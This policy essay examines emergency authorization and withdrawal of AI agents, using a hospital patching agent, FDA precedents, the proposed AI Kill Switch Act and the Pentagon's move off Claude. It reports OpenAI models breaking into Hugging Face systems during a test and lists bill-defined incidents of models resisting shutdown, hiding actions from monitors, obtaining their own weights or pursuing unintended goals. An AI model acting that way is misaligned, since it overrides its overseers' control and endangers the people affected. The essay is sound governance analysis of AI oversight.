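Anthropic had a reason for its choice, since a fix to a widely used operating system also protects the small hospitals that run it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. In June the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, some of them in healthcare, power and water. But fixing common software does not help a hospital that lacks the staff to install the update. Some launch partners, such as Amazon, also had commercial ties to Anthropic.

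Letting officials choose who gets access would not remove the risk of favoritism. The June order lets developers and the government pick "trusted partners" together, without published criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that the government will in effect pick which firms "win" the market. The Federation cites an earlier CISA partnership with industry, whose first members were mostly large cloud and security companies and whose unclear entry rules were criticized by the agency's own advisers. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria covering a partner's role in critical infrastructure, its security, the public benefit of its access, and its willingness to log its use. Partners could not be selected on the basis of a commercial relationship with the developer. The one-time cost would be about $2.5 million, which is small for a rule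 that would make favoritism much easier to spot.

In the hospital case, the definition of the emergency mostly settles which hospitals can use the system, because every hospital running the flawed software qualifies. The regulator would still have to decide which hospitals join first. It could draw the first 20 by lot, with fixed numbers of large, medium and small hospitals. A lottery would be fair, and the first stage would better show how the system is likely to perform at the rest, since a clean record at 20 well-staffed city hospitals shows little about rural ones. Small hospitals would need engineers on loan to approve the patches.

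### Who should test

The National Cancer Institute began checking antibody kits five weeks after they went on sale. An independent tester should finish evaluating the hospital agent before the first hospital uses it. Several bodies could do this work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant experience in the US government. It tested GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Fable 5, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the Federation of American Scientists describes CAISI's budget as very limited and doubts that the center could evaluate many models within the 30 days the June order allows.

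The UK AI Security Institute has built two simulated networks for multistep cyberattacks, the closest thing available to a replica hospital. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. The institute could give a useful second opinion, but an American regulator could not make its decision depend on a foreign agency's schedule.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centers for the evaluations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already do classified work for the military and take no money from AI developers. The Federation roughly estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and require 38 to 58 staff-years of work for 15 to 30 evaluations.

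Private assessors could handle more volume. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, would work better. ARI replies that no healthy market of this kind exists yet. It would have the government do all the testing at first and bring in accredited firms later. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. Khan notes that because there are roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster as well as more independent.

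According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three bills in Congress split on the same question:

| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block release and, almost from the start, issue emergency halting orders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
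| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| ARI's blueprint | Government, joined later by accredited firms | Emergency order, subject to court review |
| Federation of American Scientists' memo | Federally funded research centers | None, because the June order is voluntary |

Support for outside testing is broad. In September, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory, and the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But neither Hashim and colleagues' account of the bills nor the other two proposals include a process for putting a system into use in an emergency. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act and ARI's blueprint are for stopping a model.

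In an emergency, the government or its research centers should do the first round of testing. Letting the developer choose and pay the verifier would be too close to what happened in 2020, when companies selling antibody tests supplied their own validation. Private firms make more sense later, for checking the logs of hundreds of hospitals.

### Whether the conditions bring back the delay

An essay from the University of Maryland argues that FDA-style vetting targets the wrong point and hurts the people who defend critical infrastructure. The same complaint could be made about the hospital conditions. If officials had to define failure, build replicas, find testers and vet 500 hospitals during an attack, the attack might be over before they finished.

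That would be slow, judging by the Federation of American Scientists' figures, which work out at two staff-years or more per evaluation, including equipment and reports. Finishing one in a week would take about 100 people. Vetting users takes time too. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for its lowest security tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, but high demand is delaying the middle tier. It sets no target for the highest tier, which it reviews with the US government.

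Most of this work does not depend on the details of an attack, so officials can do it in advance. They can build the replica networks, write a short application template, sign agreements with hospitals, and decide what counts as a failure. Developers can register their agents and let the testers try them. When an attack begins, the testers would only have to add the new flaw to the replicas and rerun the trials on the current version of the agent. If each trial took four hours and 50 replicas ran at once, 300 trials would take a day. Rules prepared in advance allowed the FDA to authorize the CDC's test in a day.

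Prepared tests also have weaknesses. Developers may train their agents on them, so testers should keep some replicas secret, as the FDA did with the contents of its blinded virus samples. The replicas will also go out of date as hospitals buy new equipment. Maintaining the tests requires funding even in years without an emergency, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff and funding and proposed further cuts.

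Some attacks spread within hours, too fast even for a one-day test. The EUA law allows a declaration when there is only a significant potential for an emergency. If an AI law did the same, a regulator could authorize a registered agent as soon as someone discovers a dangerous flaw. A developer that offers an untested agent during an attack would still face days of delay, and in that case hospitals would probably do better to disconnect the software and work on paper.

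## How an emergency authorization for AI could be ended

Once hospitals are using the agent, officials need a way to take it out again. They have more choices than leaving it running or banning it:

| Ending | What happens | When it fits | Example from the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Permission lapses on a set date or event | The emergency is over, or promised evidence has not arrived | The last affected hospital patches its software |
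| Suspension | Use stops for a short time while officials investigate | A serious failure has an unknown cause | The agent acts outside a hospital's network |
| Narrowing | Some users or tasks lose permission | Failures cluster in one setting | The agent keeps breaking old imaging software |
| Rollback | Users return to an earlier version or a backup system | A new version performs worse than the old one | After an update, engineers reject twice as many patches |
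| Revocation | Permission ends for good | Harm outweighs benefit and no quick repair would change that | The agent still proposes harmful patches after two repairs |

An emergency authorization for AI needs both an expiry date and an event that ends it, whichever comes first. If only an event could end it, such as all hospitals installing a patch, a single hospital that never did so could keep the authorization in force for years.

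Officials can suspend a hosted model on weaker evidence than they would need to revoke its authorization, because the provider can switch the model back on if the suspension was a mistake. But a suspension with no time limit has the same effect as a revocation, without anyone having to give reasons. Every suspension should therefore include a date by which the regulator must publish a decision.

Rollback works only if the earlier version is still available and still safe. If the update closed a security hole, going back reopens it.

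### Who has to prove what

Often nobody will have enough evidence to show whether a system works. In those cases, the system stays in use if the regulator has to prove that it fails, but is withdrawn if the developer has to prove that it works.

The EUA law puts most of the burden of ending an authorization on the regulator, because the FDA needs a legal ground to revoke one even when the test is poor. Tests on the FDA's notification lists had the same protection without any review until November 2021, when the agency began requiring developers to confirm that they still wanted their tests reviewed.

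The developer should have to show that an emergency authorization of its AI system should continue. It has the logs and the engineers, and it received the authorization on the promise of better evidence later. Without that evidence, the regulator knows no more after three months than it did on the first day. A lack of complaints proves little, since users reported almost nothing about the unreviewed Covid-19 tests.

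The regulator could set the burden of proof for renewal as a number of patches without a serious failure, such as 1,000 after 30 days and 3,000 after 60. By the rule of three, 1,000 such patches would put the highest plausible failure rate at 0.3%, and 3,000 would put it at 0.1%.

The objection is that a good system could lose its permission because of missing paperwork, and hospitals under attack would be harmed by the mistake. The regulator might also be late, as the FDA was with hundreds of applications. The rule could therefore depend on who missed the deadline. If the developer did not file, the permission would end. If the developer filed and the regulator did not answer, current users would keep the system for one short extension, but no new users could join. The extension would protect the hospitals, and the bar on new users would give the developer a reason to press for an answer.

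The case for putting the burden on the developer is weaker when a product is already lawfully on sale. Its maker received no special permission, so a government that wants to stop the sale should have to explain why.

### Failures before removal

The cost of a slow ending is easy to estimate:

failures before removal = uses per day × failure rate × days until use stops

Suppose people use an AI system 50,000 times a day and it fails 0.5% of the time, or 250 times a day. If use stops after 14 days, the system will have failed 3,500 times. If use stops after 359 days, which is how long one antibody test stayed on the FDA's list before the agency refused it, the system will have failed 89,750 times. This calculation treats all failures as equal, so a regulator also needs some idea of how bad an average failure is.

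The delay consists of detecting the problem, deciding what to do, and removing the system. If detection takes ten of the 14 days, the decision three, and removal one, halving the detection time prevents 1,250 failures, while halving the removal time prevents 125. For a hosted model, money is therefore usually better spent on finding faults than on removing the system faster.

Regular checks of a random sample of outputs reveal excess failures sooner. Suppose the regulator accepted a failure rate of 0.1% but the true rate is 0.5%. Reviewers who check 1,000 random outputs a day would find about five failures a day instead of one. An alarm set at four failures in a day would have a nearly three-in-four chance of going off on the first day and a 93% chance of going off within two days. If the true rate were 0.1%, the alarm would go off falsely about once every seven weeks. These figures assume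 that reviewers can recognize a wrong answer, which is realistic for a software patch but much harder for medical advice.

Decisions go faster when a named official has written criteria and a deadline. After the FDA had Chembio's poor test results, it took at least 25 days to revoke the authorization. A delay that long would mean another 6,250 failures in this example. If officials could suspend an authorization on suspicion, they would avoid most of that delay, because they could argue about the evidence after use had stopped.

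Removal takes hours if the provider switches off a hosted model and months if customers phase it out. Because use falls during a phase-out, so do failures. If use declines evenly to zero over 180 days, the phase-out causes as many failures as 90 days of full use, or 22,500 at this example's rate of 250 a day.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would set out how the government could stop a large model already in use, but it would not create an emergency authorization.

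The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

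Read literally, the revenue test excludes new models. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted against it in June and had earned nothing in 2025. This gap would matter a great deal because a system with an emergency authorization would usually be new. The secretary could close it by rule or by treating all of a company's models as one technology.

Within 90 days, the secretary would also have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

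- stop the model from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. In the earlier example, 3,750 more failures would occur by the time the report was due.

In writing the rule, the secretary would have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill requires only that the secretary consider these things, so the final rule could require an off switch without requiring a backup. The government's voluntary standards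 for shutting down a model would be due 90 days after the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before they saw the standards.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four types of incident, all outside structured testing:

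1. The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, tell users about the order as far as is practical, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance by audit, inspection or other means and report to Congress.

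A company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of its issue. The company would therefore have a decision on its petition within about a week, but if the secretary refused by not answering, the court would have no reasons for the refusal to examine.

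After notice and a hearing, penalties can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the model after 25 days. The threat is weaker for a company that earns many times that amount.

The bill also excuses a minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency might escape a penalty under this clause.

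### What the bill leaves open

Ordinary inaccuracy would rarely lead to an order. If each of the 250 daily failures in the earlier example cost $1,000, the damage would take 400 days to reach $100 million. A poor AI product, comparable to a bad antibody test, could stay in use for more than a year, so the bill does not replace a regulator that can withdraw permission because a system does not work.

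The bill also focuses on what a model does on its own. Officials restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, without showing that it had hurt anyone. Such an order would probably have been unlawful under the bill, though a lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model is acting against its developer's instructions.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower and requires that an incident has already happened. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, could come before any damage, but a dangerous flaw discovered before an incident would not be enough for an order.

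Even the incident that prompted the bill might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the models got out. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

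The bill does not set an end date for an order or specify what a company must show to get its model back, and these were the main gaps in June. It would also exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect trade secrets and security details but make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, as saying that nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch.

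### Open-weight and stolen copies

Lieu has acknowledged that the bill, as written, does not cover open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can download the files and change them, so a government cannot work with the developer to fix them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out adding them to the bill's alert system later.

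A regulator could still end the authorized use of an open-weight model. It could require each hospital to register its copies, keep them on its own servers and confirm that it had deleted them when the authorization ended. Insurance and legal protection could end on the same day, which would give hospitals a strong reason to comply. Websites that host the model could take it down, though copies would go on circulating.

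The harm from copies that remain after revocation depends on who has them. Suppose 2% of the 50,000 daily uses continue. At the same failure rate, accidental failures would fall from 250 a day to five a day, or about 1,800 a year. But if the danger is deliberate misuse, use could continue indefinitely, and revocation may have almost no effect on the harm.

A stolen copy of a hosted model creates the same problem, even if the developer never published the model. The bill treats a model that obtains its own weights without authorization as a loss-of-control scenario, but it does not list theft by a person. An emergency authorization should therefore set security requirements for the weights from the first day and require the developer to report a suspected theft within hours.

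After a revocation, the developer should keep the weights rather than destroy them, because investigators may need to reproduce the failure and the revocation may turn out to be a mistake. The developer should store them under tight security, since any preserved copy could be stolen.

### Systems that people have come to depend on

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a large organization removing an AI model it relied on. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that on February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. It also reported that until shortly before then, Claude had been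 the only AI model authorized in classified settings.

In March, Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report on the first weeks. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. The software company Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven, an intelligence analysis and targeting system, and rebuild parts of the software. Some employees deliberately delayed, and the technology chief of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Sources told Reuters that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the government had labeled its maker a supply-chain risk.

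The Pentagon moved off Claude faster than the contractor expected. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, having missed its end-of-August deadline. Removal took about seven months, even though Anthropic hosts its models and had shut off Fable 5 in an evening.

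The Pentagon may have shortened its usual certification, and Michael had reason to describe the move as a success. In addition, the dispute was about contract terms, so officials were not rushing to remove a model that gave wrong answers. If the model had developed a dangerous fault, they would have had to choose between continuing to use it and sending people back to spreadsheets during a military operation.

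Switching to a replacement model may also increase errors at first, even if the new model is better on average. A researcher who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. An emergency authorization should require a backup before anyone uses the system, as well as drills in which staff turn the system off and work without it. An earlier version from the same supplier is not always enough. In June, Anthropic's older models could take over some of Fable's work, but the Pentagon had to stop using Anthropic altogether. At the hospitals, the backup could be engineers who install the patches themselves, with paper records for any system they have to disconnect.

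Even with a backup, the regulator may have to choose between ending the authorization at once and winding it down. A wind-down makes sense only if losing the system immediately would do more damage than its failures during the extra days. That will rarely be true when the danger is an agent acting outside its permitted network.

### What an agent has already done

Switching off the hospital agent leaves every patch it installed in place. By the earlier estimate, about 20 harmful patches could still be running across the 500 hospitals, and nobody would know which ones. Engineers would need 5,000 hours to check all 10,000 patches at half an hour each, just after the hospitals had lost the agent's help.

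Records made beforehand can shorten that work. The agent could save a copy of each system before changing it and log the reason for the change. Engineers could then sort the patches by type and start with those most like the ones that failed. The regulator should require these records as a condition of the authorization, because nobody can rebuild them afterwards.

An agent that is stopped halfway through an installation may leave the system in a worse state than either the old or the new version. The developer should define safe stopping points and show in trials that the agent reaches one quickly. Engineers also need to cancel the agent's passwords and look for anything it left running, such as a scheduled task or a program it wrote, which can continue without the model.

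The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its records and tell users how an order might affect them. But the company would not have to tell them which of the model's earlier actions might be wrong, and nobody would have to reverse those actions. The FDA left the same gap in 2020 for patients with false test results.

### A model that changes after authorization

Chembio and CLEW both needed the FDA's agreement before changing their products. AI developers often update their models, and even a small change can have side effects. The safeguard Anthropic added to Fable 5, for example, also blocked more harmless requests.

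If the authorization covered whatever version the developer was running, the evidence behind it could soon be out of date. A record of three thousand clean patches by one version is a poor guide to how the next will perform. Freezing the system completely would also be unsafe, because the developer could not fix a security hole without waiting for permission.

A workable rule would authorize one named version and let the developer replace it after rerunning the agreed trials. These could take about a day on replica networks that testers had already built. The old version would stay available for rollback during the first weeks. For an urgent security fix, the developer could update first and run the trials afterwards, as long as engineers kept approving every patch. The count of clean patches would restart with each version, which would slow the developer's progress toward renewal but also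 discourage unnecessary changes.

The Kill Switch Act has no rule on updates. It is unclear whether a government order to shut down a model would cover a corrected version that the company released the next day.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Officials can decide case by case when to end or limit an authorization, or they can specify in advance the events that will do so. Many AI developers already set triggers in advance in their safety frameworks. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a developer announces how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what result will count as crossing a threshold, and what protections it will then add.

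A framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has three risk tiers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" marking unacceptable risk. Approaching a yellow line calls for extra protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers define tiers of ability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might exceed the highest tier. These estimates give the authorities time to plan.

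Governments have also set triggers for reporting. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, and California's gives them 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All of these deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in the Kill Switch Act.

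Ability thresholds alone are a poor basis for ending an emergency authorization. They concern what a model could do if misused, but the hospitals also need to know how often it breaks things. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and contrast it with fire escapes. Ending an authorization needs something closer to a fire escape, such as a limit on harmful patches.

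That limit must be set carefully because a count can mislead when there are few patches. Suppose the regulator suspends the agent after one harmful proposal among the first 400 patches. A good agent, with a true rate of 0.1%, would reach that limit about a third of the time. If the limit is three, the good agent would reach it less than 1% of the time, but an agent with a rate of 1% would stay below it about one time in four. A limit of one is reasonable for a one-day suspension but much too strict for revocation.

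Case-by-case judgment can deal with problems nobody foresaw. In 2020, much of the harm from antibody tests came from people who took a positive result as proof of immunity, and a trigger based on accuracy would not have caught that.

The weakness of ending an authorization at the government's discretion is that nobody outside can predict or check the decision. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, points out that the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the American government then had it disabled within 24 hours of a company's complaint. The FDA had a similar problem with the tests it tolerated, which is why the GAO wanted the agency to decide beforehand when to stop tolerating them.

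Fixed triggers and official judgment can work together. A trigger could suspend or narrow use automatically, and officials would then decide whether to revoke the permission or restore it. Officials could also suspend a system without a trigger, as long as they published a reason within a few days. The triggers should be events that the hospitals can count themselves, such as rejected patches or actions outside the network, because these leave less room for dispute than thresholds based on a system's abilities.
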